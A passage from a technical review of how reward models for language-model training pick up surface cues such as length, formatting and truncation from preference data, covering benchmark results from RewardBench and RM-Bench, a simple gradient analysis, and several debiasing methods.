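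They also trained separate models on four qualities labeled in UltraFeedback: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average test accuracy was 88% with full responses, 88.25% with the first half, 87% with the first 40%, 85.5% with the first 30%, 79.5% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%.

These results show how early in a response the label can be predicted. Sometimes the opening gives a good reason for the label, such as a misunderstanding of the question. In other pairs, it may only reveal the writer's style. Length could also help, because truncating both responses to the same percentage preserves which is longer.

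Qi and colleagues cut both responses, so a broken last sentence doesn't indicate which one was rejected. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when only the rejected response is cut. If a benchmark maker creates the rejected response by truncating a copy of the chosen one, the two texts differ only at the end, and a reward model can tell them apart by a missing full stop.

### From artificial errors to natural ones

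The direct test would be to train a reward model on pairs in which only the rejected response is truncated or corrupted, then measure its accuracy on natural errors. A large drop would suggest the model had learned to recognise the damage. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that reports these numbers.

Malik and colleagues come closest with their finding that natural mistakes are harder to catch than requested ones, but they compared test sets and did not vary the reward models' training data.

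*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 corrupted reasoning steps based on templates for logical rules. Some make a statement false, for example by confusing AND with OR. Others break the structure of the argument by applying a rule backwards or leaving out a prerequisite. The researchers had to reduce the share of the most common template errors so that these wouldn't dominate. Without such a correction, a script produces the errors its templates make easy, in proportions that may differ greatly from those in mistakes people or models make.

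Getting the proportions right may still not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 solutions to multiplication problems in which a language model had made a calculation error, and cut each one just before the first wrong step. For each, it then drew 10,000 wrong steps from the program that produced its artificial errors. Nearly all the model's own errors appeared among them at least once, and the program often gave them high probability. Training on the artificial errors still did not teach language models to correct themselves.

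A reward model scores someone else's solution rather than correcting its own, so it might do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that training on artificial errors carries over to natural ones, even when the errors match.

### RewardBench's code pairs

An edit can also be so small that it leaves very few cues that a simple rule could use. RewardBench has 984 code pairs from 164 programming problems in six languages. In many pairs, the correct and buggy programs differ by one or two tokens.

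The bugs come from *OctoPack* (2023), a project on training language models to write code. One of its researchers planted them by hand in correct solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Of the 164 bugs, 33 leave out code the program needs and 31 add code that causes a mistake. The other 100 substitute a wrong value, operator, variable or function. In one, a program that multiplies numbers starts its running product at 0 instead of 1, so the result is always 0.

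Length is almost no help in predicting these labels. A rule that picks the longer program should get the 33 pairs with missing code right and the 31 with extra code wrong. If it got half of the other 100 right, it would score 83 out of 164, or 51%.

The best models score far higher than that. ArmoRM scored between 92.1% and 98.2% depending on the language, and GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to judge, scored between 96.0% and 99.4%. A preference for length can't explain these results. Familiarity might explain part of them, because HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021 and the correct versions may have been in the models' training data.

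One set of scores suggests that even these pairs contain some unintended cue. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, which ranked nearly all the maths pairs the wrong way round, had these results on code:

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| C++ | 0.6% |
| Java | 50.6% |
| Rust | 57.9% |
| Go | 82.3% |
| JavaScript | 90.9% |
| Python | 100.0% |

One model in Lambert and colleagues' results ranked only one of 164 C++ pairs correctly, but every Python pair, even though each problem has the same type of bug in all six languages. A model that recognised bugs might do somewhat better in one language than another, but it wouldn't rank the buggy program higher almost every time in C++ and never in Python. The pattern could come from a consistent difference in how the two programs are laid out, or from a fault in the scoring code. Lambert and colleagues do not explain it, and no other model in their results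 shows such a wide range. The model's average over the six languages is 64%, which by itself would look like a modest ability to find bugs.

### Eight edits to reasoning traces

Damaged responses also help researchers study how a reward model reacts to particular changes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution instead of the response as a whole. A 2025 abstract for the paper introduced the procedure as PRMProbe.

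The researchers started with solutions from ProcessBench, a set of worked maths solutions with errors marked by people. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit and checked that each edit did what they intended, reviewing by hand any case where the score changed by more than 0.5. Four kinds keep the reasoning the same and should not change the score. The other four are meant to damage the reasoning or its match to the question, and should lower the score.

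The table gives the average change in a solution's score after editing (edited score minus original score) for two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B.

| Edit | What changes | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | the wording of a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More verbose | extra words, same content | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Less verbose | fewer words, same content | −0.01 | −0.04 |
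| Reordering | the order of statements within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question shuffling | an unrelated question replaces the original | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numerical change | the question has new numbers, the solution keeps the old ones | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Hallucination | a step gains a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removal | the question disappears | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Length and wording have little effect on either model's scores, so the length bias found in ordinary reward models is not evident here. The harmful edits affect the scores unevenly. When a step gains a false assumption, Skywork's score falls by only 0.15 on average. Qwen's falls by an average of 0.78, with many of the altered solutions losing nearly the whole score and a substantial number losing almost nothing.

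Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models work as "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". These edits support only part of that claim. Adding a false assumption leaves the text fluent, and the models often miss it. But a pure fluency detector would not lower its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question have changed. The researchers also base their conclusion on experiments in which they optimised text to get high scores.

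A small average fall may also partly reflect low starting scores, because ProcessBench includes flawed solutions and a solution that starts at 0.3 can't lose more than 0.3. The comparison between the two models is unclear too, because Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises shuffled questions while Qwen largely fails to, but Qwen's score falls further in their averages.

Only the hallucination edit damages the solution, since the other three harmful edits change or remove the question. In the published example, GPT-4o adds a sentence beginning "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20". If the other additions are worded similarly, a search for "assuming" would find many of them, just as a search for emphatic words would work in the pen example. The two process reward models might have done better on these edits by using such a shortcut.

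The reordering edit is mild because it moves statements only within a step. *EST-PRM* (2026) reordered whole steps and found that this could raise scores. Of the manipulations tested, reordering inflated scores most often for Math-Shepherd and a Skywork process reward model, while Qwen and DeepSeek models were more sensitive to changes in the number of steps. A benchmark maker therefore can't assume that shuffling a solution will lower its score from every reward model, even if the disorder is obvious to a reader. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models score some nonsense above good answers, so rejecting obvious nonsense in a benchmark does not show that a model rejects nonsense in general.

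## How a reward model learns to rely on a surface cue

Once a reward model can use a surface cue to rank a training pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair has little further effect on the model under the pairwise loss, so the model learns little about content from it.

### What one pair teaches

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two things it can detect in a response, length and quality, with weights $a$ and $b$. The chosen response then leads the rejected one by

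$$m = a\,\Delta L + b\,\Delta Q,$$

where $\Delta L$ and $\Delta Q$ are the chosen response's length and quality minus the rejected one's. The loss on the pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and its slopes with respect to the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta L, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta Q.$$

Each training step moves the weights against the slope of the loss, so the pair raises the quality weight $b$ in proportion to $\sigma(-m)\,\Delta Q$. The quality difference $\Delta Q$ is fixed, but $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the lead $m$ grows. It is 0.5 at the start, when both weights are zero, and about 0.047 once length alone gives a lead of 3. At that point, a step on the pair raises $b$ about a tenth as much as it did at first.

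The same factor also shrinks the updates to the length weight, so it can't by itself explain why the model relies more on length than on quality. That requires the model to learn length faster, which is plausible because counting words is much easier than checking a proof. Suppose that $\Delta L = 3$ and $\Delta Q = 1$ in every training pair, in units that reflect how strongly each difference registers inside the model. Each update then raises $a$ three times as much as $b$. By the time the lead reaches 3, $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, so length supplies 2.7 points of the lead and quality 0.3. More training doesn't correct this, because every update has the same proportions.

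Here is how that model would do on three kinds of test pair:

| Test pair | $\Delta L$ | $\Delta Q$ | Lead of chosen response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made like the training pairs | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | right |
| Equal lengths | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | right, but only just |
| Rejected response longer | −3 | 1 | −2.4 | wrong |

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for the general effect. In its example, every item in a class has one feature, and only some have a second. A network trained by gradient descent won't confidently classify an item that has only the second feature, even if that feature never occurs outside the class.

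A small change in the data can make a model rely on a surface cue. In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network learned to separate two groups of points using both their horizontal and vertical positions. After a slight shift made the groups separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal position. This network is a toy classifier, but it uses the same kind of loss as a reward model.

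### How conflicting pairs limit a cue

A pair is aligned if the cue points to the chosen response and conflicting if it points to the rejected one. When length puts the rejected response's score 3 above the chosen one's, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.953, about twenty times its value in an aligned pair with the same length difference. A few conflicting pairs can therefore offset many aligned ones.

If the length difference is the same size in every pair, a share $p$ of the pairs is aligned, and quality plays no part, the length weight stops growing when

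$$p\,\sigma(-m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Aligned pairs | Lead from length when its weight stops growing | $\sigma(-m)$ in an aligned pair |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 100% | no limit | falls towards 0 |

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the chosen response is the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. On this simple account, length would barely slow learning about quality in such data. But if a script truncates every rejected response, the chosen response is longer in every pair, and nothing stops the weight on length from growing.

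The problem is hardest to notice when the same script produces the training and test pairs. If a developer holds out part of a dataset whose wrong answers were made by truncation, all the test pairs will be like those in the first row of the earlier table, and accuracy will be close to 100%. On natural mistakes, where length may not help, accuracy depends on the small weight the model gives to quality.

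Giving chosen and rejected responses the same average length may not stop a reward model from relying on length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Moya and colleagues (2026), who traced reliance on irrelevant features to two sources. One is that chosen responses have more of the feature on average. The other is a correlation between the feature and real quality, which can remain after the averages match.

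### Length in trained reward models

The best-known early evidence that trained reward models depend heavily on length comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets, starting from Llama 7B, and used each one to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a formula in place of the reward model:

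$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The formula gives its highest score to a response of exactly $L$ tokens, whatever the response contains. The researchers set $L$ to between 120 and 250, depending on the dataset, to encourage longer responses than the starting model wrote.

| Dataset | Source of the preference labels | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
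|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | human annotators | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | upvotes on a question-and-answer site | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | prompts asking for good and bad replies | 63% | 64% |

Language models judged the responses against the starting model's to produce these win rates. The judges may favour long responses, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, the picked responses on WebGPT were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. They suggest that the usual penalty for diverging too far from the starting model helped the length-trained policy write more descriptive text instead of padding.

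A reward model that matches the results of a length formula may still measure more than length. To separate the effect of length from that of other changes, the researchers grouped responses into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after reinforcement learning within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the rise in score remained, so nearly all of it came from longer responses. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, where the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit, 53% remained.

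The correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, although the data only mildly favored longer responses. Correlation measures how closely scores follow length, so a small length weight can produce a high correlation if the model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model fits this explanation, since it got only 61.5% of its evaluation pairs right.

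### The shape of the length bias

A single length weight assumes that each extra word is worth the same amount. To find the actual shape of the relation, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a method with three stages:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. They train a small second network that sees only the number of tokens in a response. Its task is to predict a value that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
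3. They continue training the reward model on the pairwise loss plus a penalty for correlating with the second network's prediction. The two networks take turns, switching every eight steps, so the second one can follow any bias that remains.

Up to about 100 tokens, the reward rose almost in proportion to length. Beyond that the curve flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. Length would therefore help a reward model with this curve a lot in distinguishing a 90-token response from a 40-token truncation of it, but little in distinguishing an 800-token response from a 400-token truncation. Subtracting a fixed amount per token, a common correction, would penalise long responses too much.

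Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on human preference data released by Anthropic, in which the longer response was chosen in 58% of the pairs.

| Base model | Pairs | Ordinary training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | all | 70.1% | 69.8% |
| | chosen response longer | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| | rejected response longer | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | all | 66.4% | 67.3% |
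| | chosen response longer | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| | rejected response longer | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than one point for either model, while the gap between aligned and conflicting pairs fell from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Overall accuracy alone therefore gave no reason to prefer the corrected models, but they picked better responses in best-of-8 sampling, according to a GPT-4 judge with an adjustment for length.

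The penalty assumes that a good score should be unrelated to length, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong.

This method also requires someone to name the cue in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid that in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* by splitting the model's internal representation into two parts. The score depends on only one part. A separate predictor learns to recover the preference label from the other part, and training alters the representation to make that predictor fail, so the second part should end up with only irrelevant information.

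The method reportedly makes reward models less sensitive to length and flattery on mathematics and dialogue data. But if the longer response won every training pair, length would predict the label perfectly, and the method would exclude it from the part meant for irrelevant features. No rule that relies on the labels alone can distinguish length from quality in such data.

### Reducing the influence of shortcut pairs

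Two methods from 2026 keep the original training pairs but change how much each one counts. *DynaCF* does this while the reward model is training:

1. Before training, simple rules produce variants of each chosen response with less of a surface cue, for example by removing headings, repetition or confident phrases. Checks discard variants that change too much of the text, and variants of mathematics and code must keep all the numbers.
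2. For the first 5% of training steps, the model trains on the ordinary loss.
3. After that, at every step, the current model scores the rejected response, the original chosen response and its variants. A pair's sensitivity is the average change in the chosen response's lead, plus a penalty if a variant falls behind the rejected response.
4. The pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus its sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

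Suppose the chosen response leads by 2.0 and its one variant leads by 1.6. The sensitivity is 0.4, and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If removing the headings instead cuts the lead to 0.5, the sensitivity is 1.5 and the pair's weight is only 0.1.

The timing of the weight calculation matters. With Qwen3 4B, calculating the weights once before training lowered the reward model's score on pairs where style favours the wrong response to 38.5%, from 41.3% without weighting. Before training, the model has not yet learned any shortcuts to detect.

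Wang and colleagues use a method called patterning, which estimates how each training pair affects performance on a benchmark. Their benchmark is RM-Bench, which has three types of pairs. In Easy pairs, the chosen response is longer or more formatted. In Normal pairs, the two responses match in style, and in Hard pairs, the rejected response is the longer or more formatted one.

1. They train an ordinary reward model, here from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork data.
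2. They sample many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data well.
3. They record each copy's loss on every training pair and on the three RM-Bench splits. If copies with a low loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The negative covariance between the two losses, which they call the pair's susceptibility, measures this.
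4. They choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solve for the set of weights that should move the losses in that direction.
5. They retrain the model with these weights. About 5% of the weights come out negative, and for those pairs they swap the chosen and rejected labels.

The table shows accuracy before and after each method.

| Method and base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
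|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3 4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| *DynaCF*, Qwen3 8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 67.9 → 68.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 77.4 → 76.0 |

Patterning gave the larger gain on Hard pairs, but Easy accuracy fell by almost as much and Normal accuracy fell slightly. The two-weight model predicts these changes if the length weight shrinks and the quality weight stays the same. With *DynaCF*, accuracy on Normal pairs rose too, which suggests that the reward model also got better at judging content, as the gradient argument predicts. However, the *DynaCF* results include no measure of variation between runs, while the patterning figures are averages over five runs.

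Patterning did more than downweight pairs with long chosen responses. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the data by word count alone, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model tended to prefer the plainer response. They didn't tune this comparison, and a milder version might have done better.

Patterning also lowered accuracy where length was a good guide to the right answer. Some RM-Bench prompts sound alarming but are harmless, so a full answer is right and a short refusal is wrong. On the Easy version of these prompts, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

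The RM-Bench gains warrant some caution because patterning sets the weights using losses on that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but the researchers also looked at its results when choosing settings.

Neither method is an obvious fix for a training set in which every rejected response is truncated. If all pairs are equally sensitive to length, *DynaCF* lowers all their weights together, which leaves the balance between length and quality unchanged. It also edits only the chosen response, so the reward model can still use a sentence that breaks off in the rejected one as a cue. Patterning can swap labels, but the training set would contain no natural conflicting pairs for it to emphasise.

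### Training sets with manufactured wrong answers

Most of this evidence comes from general preference data. It shows that reward models learn length and style cues, but not that synthetic wrong answers cause them to. None of these studies trained two reward models on the same prompts and chosen responses, using synthetic errors as the rejected responses for one and natural errors for the other.

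RLCD, one of the datasets in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, has synthetic negatives made with prompts such as "generate unhelpful outputs". The researchers balanced each dataset so that the chosen response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between score and length almost disappeared, falling to −0.13 and −0.09. On RLCD, it only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Length no longer predicted the label there, so the model must have responded to something correlated with length. That could be real helpfulness, or wording that came from the prompts for bad replies.

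In a subset of 22,624 pairs in the Skywork data called magpie_ultra, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model, which has had no training in following instructions, wrote the rejected ones. All three examples that Wang and colleagues print have stray chat markup in the rejected response, which would let a reward model identify it from the markup alone. They estimated that giving these pairs more weight would help on Easy pairs more than on Hard ones in all five categories of RM-Bench, and would make Hard performance slightly worse in mathematics.

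Another subset, offsetbias, has the opposite effect. Its 8,304 pairs are designed to counter style bias. In one example, the question is about water pollution and the rejected response is a long, formatted answer about air pollution. More weight on this subset would improve Hard performance in every category. The difference suggests that how wrong answers are constructed affects which cues a reward model learns. But the subsets also differ in prompts and topics, and the estimates come from small changes around one trained model, not from retraining on each subset alone.

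*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same risk in its own training data. Its method uses a language model to improve a rejected answer or degrade a chosen one in a single relevant quality, while keeping everything else the same. The edits can still change irrelevant features, which may then appear consistently in the better or worse answer. To counter this, the method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant to that question, so extra length or bullet points should not increase the reward. In the two-weight model, such a pair differs in length but not in quality, so the scores can be equal only if the length weight falls to zero.

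## How much surface cues raise reported accuracy

A preference for long responses raises a reward model's benchmark score only if the longer response is usually correct. The increase depends on how strong the preference is and how often the longer response is correct.

### Aligned and conflicting pairs

Let $s$ be the share of aligned pairs, $A_{\text{al}}$ the reward model's accuracy on them and $A_{\text{con}}$ its accuracy on the conflicting pairs. Reported accuracy is then a weighted average:

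$$A = s\,A_{\text{al}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{con}}.$$

Suppose the correct response is the longer one in 90% of a benchmark's pairs, and a reward model gets 95% of those pairs right but only 40% of the rest. Its reported accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%. If we weight the two groups equally, its accuracy is 67.5%. A rule that always picks the longer response would score 90%, slightly more than the reward model, but 50% under equal weighting.

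The difference between the two averages is

$$A - \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{\text{al}} + A_{\text{con}}) = \left(s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(A_{\text{al}} - A_{\text{con}}\right),$$

which here is 0.4 × 55, or 22 points. The first factor describes the benchmark and the second describes the reward model. If either is zero, the two averages agree. If the rejected response is usually the longer one, the first factor is negative, and a preference for length lowers the score.

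The Qwen reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained in the ordinary way shows how much the first factor matters. Its accuracy was 24 points higher on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones, but this gap raised its overall accuracy by only about 2 points because the human preference data were close to balanced. If a script had cut every rejected response in the test set short, and the model's accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same, it would score 80.7%. That is about 12 points above the 68.8% it gets when both kinds are weighted equally.

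Equal weighting is impossible on a benchmark made entirely by truncation, because it has no conflicting pairs. A handful of conflicting pairs is also too few for a precise estimate. If 25 of 500 pairs conflict, the standard error of $A_{\text{con}}$ is about 10 points, which gives the equally weighted figure a standard error of about 5 points.

The two groups also contain different prompts. If easy questions tend to have long right answers, a reward model that ignores length will still do better on aligned pairs, and the gap will look like a length preference.

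### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, avoid this problem by testing the same right and wrong answers in several styles. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses:

- **Chat:** GPT-4o answers a factual question, then inserts an error into its answer after seeing 23 examples of how to do so. People check both versions.
- **Code and maths:** the researchers sample several solutions and keep one that is right and one that is wrong, according to unit tests or a reference answer. These mistakes are natural ones.
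- **Safety:** besides the harmless prompts that sound alarming, there are harmful ones, for which a refusal is right.

An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rejected responses to the harmful prompts, so which model wrote a response is still a cue there.

GPT-4o's usual answers are long and use Markdown for headings, lists and bold type. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting from each response to make a second version, then summarise the second version to make a third. Pairing each of the three chosen versions with each of the three rejected versions gives nine pairings per prompt.

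One prompt is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The chosen response explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, in which a system is in two states at once. The rejected response says it illustrates quantum entanglement, a link between the states of separate particles. The concise versions of the two responses differ only in that one word.

Imagine a reward model that gives 1.5 points for the right concept, plus a style bonus of 0 for a concise response, 2 for a detailed one and 3 for a detailed one with Markdown. It would rank the nine pairings as follows, with each response's score in brackets:

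| | Rejected, concise (0) | Rejected, detailed (2) | Rejected, Markdown (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, concise (1.5) | Normal: win | Hard: loss | Hard: loss |
| Chosen, detailed (3.5) | Easy: win | Normal: win | Hard: win |
| Chosen, Markdown (4.5) | Easy: win | Easy: win | Normal: win |

The model's accuracy is 100% on Easy, 100% on Normal and 33% on Hard. It always detects the error but gives it less weight than the style, so a Hard score below 50% doesn't mean that a reward model can't tell correct answers from wrong ones. A model that scored only style would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and, by guessing, 50% on Normal. Its average over all nine pairings would be 50%, so relying only on style gives no advantage on that average.

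The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Substituting the wrong term, "entanglement", lowered the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

### What the 2024 scores show

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These six show the range:

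| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 63.5% |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 52.2% |

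Normal accuracy is the baseline because both responses have the same style. Skywork's accuracy is 14 points higher than this when style points to the correct response and 28 points lower when it points to the wrong one.

A benchmark of only Easy pairs would make the Skywork and Tülu models look almost equally good, at 89.0% and 87.0%. On Normal pairs they are 20 points apart, and the Tülu model is only slightly better than guessing. Style accounts for about 33 points of its Easy score.

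SOLAR, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model, does better on Hard than on Easy. It tends to score shorter, plainer responses higher, so a benchmark of Easy pairs would understate its accuracy by about 10 points.

The same reward model can also respond to style in one domain and hardly at all in another, so a single figure for its style preference would hide the difference. InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 92.4% on Easy chat pairs and 23.7% on Hard ones, but in maths it scored 64.9% on Easy and 67.4% on Hard.

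Some of the Hard labels may be debatable. One of the examples that teach GPT-4o to insert errors attributes relativity to Isaac Newton, and another adds pepper to a stir-fry recipe that calls only for salt. Someone who wants to cook might reasonably prefer a full recipe with stray pepper to a correct one-sentence summary, so a reward model that picks the longer response in such a pair isn't clearly wrong. This objection is weak for code and maths, where the wrong response fails the task.

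The styles aren't perfectly matched either. In the detailed version of the chat part, the rejected responses average 406 tokens and the chosen ones 351, so even some Normal pairs may work against a model that favours longer responses. In maths the averages are almost identical. Liu, Yao and colleagues also point out that length and Markdown are only two of many possible cues. They noticed that one reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation.

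Across four reward models and the policies trained with them, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policies' performance on downstream tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. Neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this is only mild support for RM-Bench as the better guide to how well a reward model trains a policy.

### Scores from 2026

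Reward models trained in the ordinary way still scored 40 to 50 points lower on Hard pairs than on Easy ones in *DynaCF* and in Wang and colleagues' patterning experiments, both from 2026. Skywork and RM-Mistral-7B had a similar gap in 2024.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports Hard scores for five public reward models, four of them from 2024. It also introduces a second test, Arena-StyleConflict, built from votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers.

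| Reward model | Chat, Hard | Code, Hard | Maths, Hard | Safety, Hard | Mean of the four | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 54.9% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 44.4% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
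| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 46.0% | 34.1% |

The mean column weights the four domains equally, as the original RM-Bench scores do. Liu, Miao and colleagues weight them by size, which gives safety a third of the total and raises every model's score. RM-Mistral-7B scores 44.6% with their weighting but 37.8% with equal weighting, much closer to the 34.9% it scored in 2024. The remaining difference may come from changes to the test, since the chat percentages are consistent with 183 prompts in the 2024 paper and 129 in the 2026 paper.

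The Skywork model, the newest of the five, has the best mean score despite having only 1.7 billion parameters, but it still scores well below 50% in chat. Many of the safety pairs only require telling a refusal from an answer, so the high safety scores are less impressive than they look. We can't tell from these scores how the largest current reward models would do.

To build Arena-StyleConflict, the researchers kept English, single-turn comparisons that didn't involve code and had a clear winner. From these, they sampled 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown.

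Every pair in this set is conflicting, so $s$ is 0 and the score is $A_{\text{con}}$. Always choosing the longer response gives 0% and always choosing the shorter one gives 100%, so a high score does not prove good judgement.

A perfect score isn't realistic either, because keeping only votes for the shorter response raises the share of votes that are mistakes. Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of comparisons and voters pick the better one 80% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, the shorter response wins 380 votes, and 140 of those are mistakes. A judge that always identified the better response would agree with only 63% of the votes kept. Even by that lower standard, scores between 20% and 36% suggest that four of the five reward models strongly favour long or formatted responses.

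### Editing out a preference

Liu, Miao and colleagues built these tests into a study of a correction method. All five reward models compute their score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers representing the response inside the model, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The method first finds a direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move when a response has more of some attribute, such as length or confident wording. It then changes the weights to

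$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, moving along $C$ no longer changes the score, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it changes the score half as much. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, with a limit on how much accuracy could fall on held-out preference pairs. For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to correct using the responses and scores, but not the labels.

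Combining several corrections raised average Hard accuracy, weighted by domain size, from 52.5% to 60.8%, and average accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict from 32.8% to 50.8%. The corrections didn't change the model's internal representation of each response, so that representation already contained the information needed to rank the extra pairs correctly, but the original weights overemphasized other features.

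However, a general shift towards short, plain responses would also raise both scores, since both tests contain only conflicting pairs. The limit on lost accuracy is one safeguard against this, and a training experiment with RM-Mistral-7B is another. A Qwen3 4B policy trained with the edited reward model wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 with the original, and a language model judge rated its answers slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29).

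### When a length preference costs accuracy

If a preference for length had raised scores across RewardBench, removing it should lower them. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found the opposite. They adjusted the scores of existing reward models without retraining them:

1. They collect the length and score of all 5,970 responses in the benchmark's 2,985 pairs.
2. For each length, they fit a line through the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. The line's value at that length is the score one would expect from length alone.
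3. They subtract this expected score from the response's actual score and compare what is left.

Suppose a 400-character chosen response scores 1.0 and a 1,600-character rejected response scores 1.8. If the expected scores at those lengths are 0.2 and 1.3, subtracting them gives adjusted scores of 0.8 and 0.5, so the chosen response now scores higher.

The most successful version first subtracts a fixed 0.001 points per character and then applies these steps. It raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Four models got worse, none by more than about a point. A similar correction for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by about 1.8 points on average.

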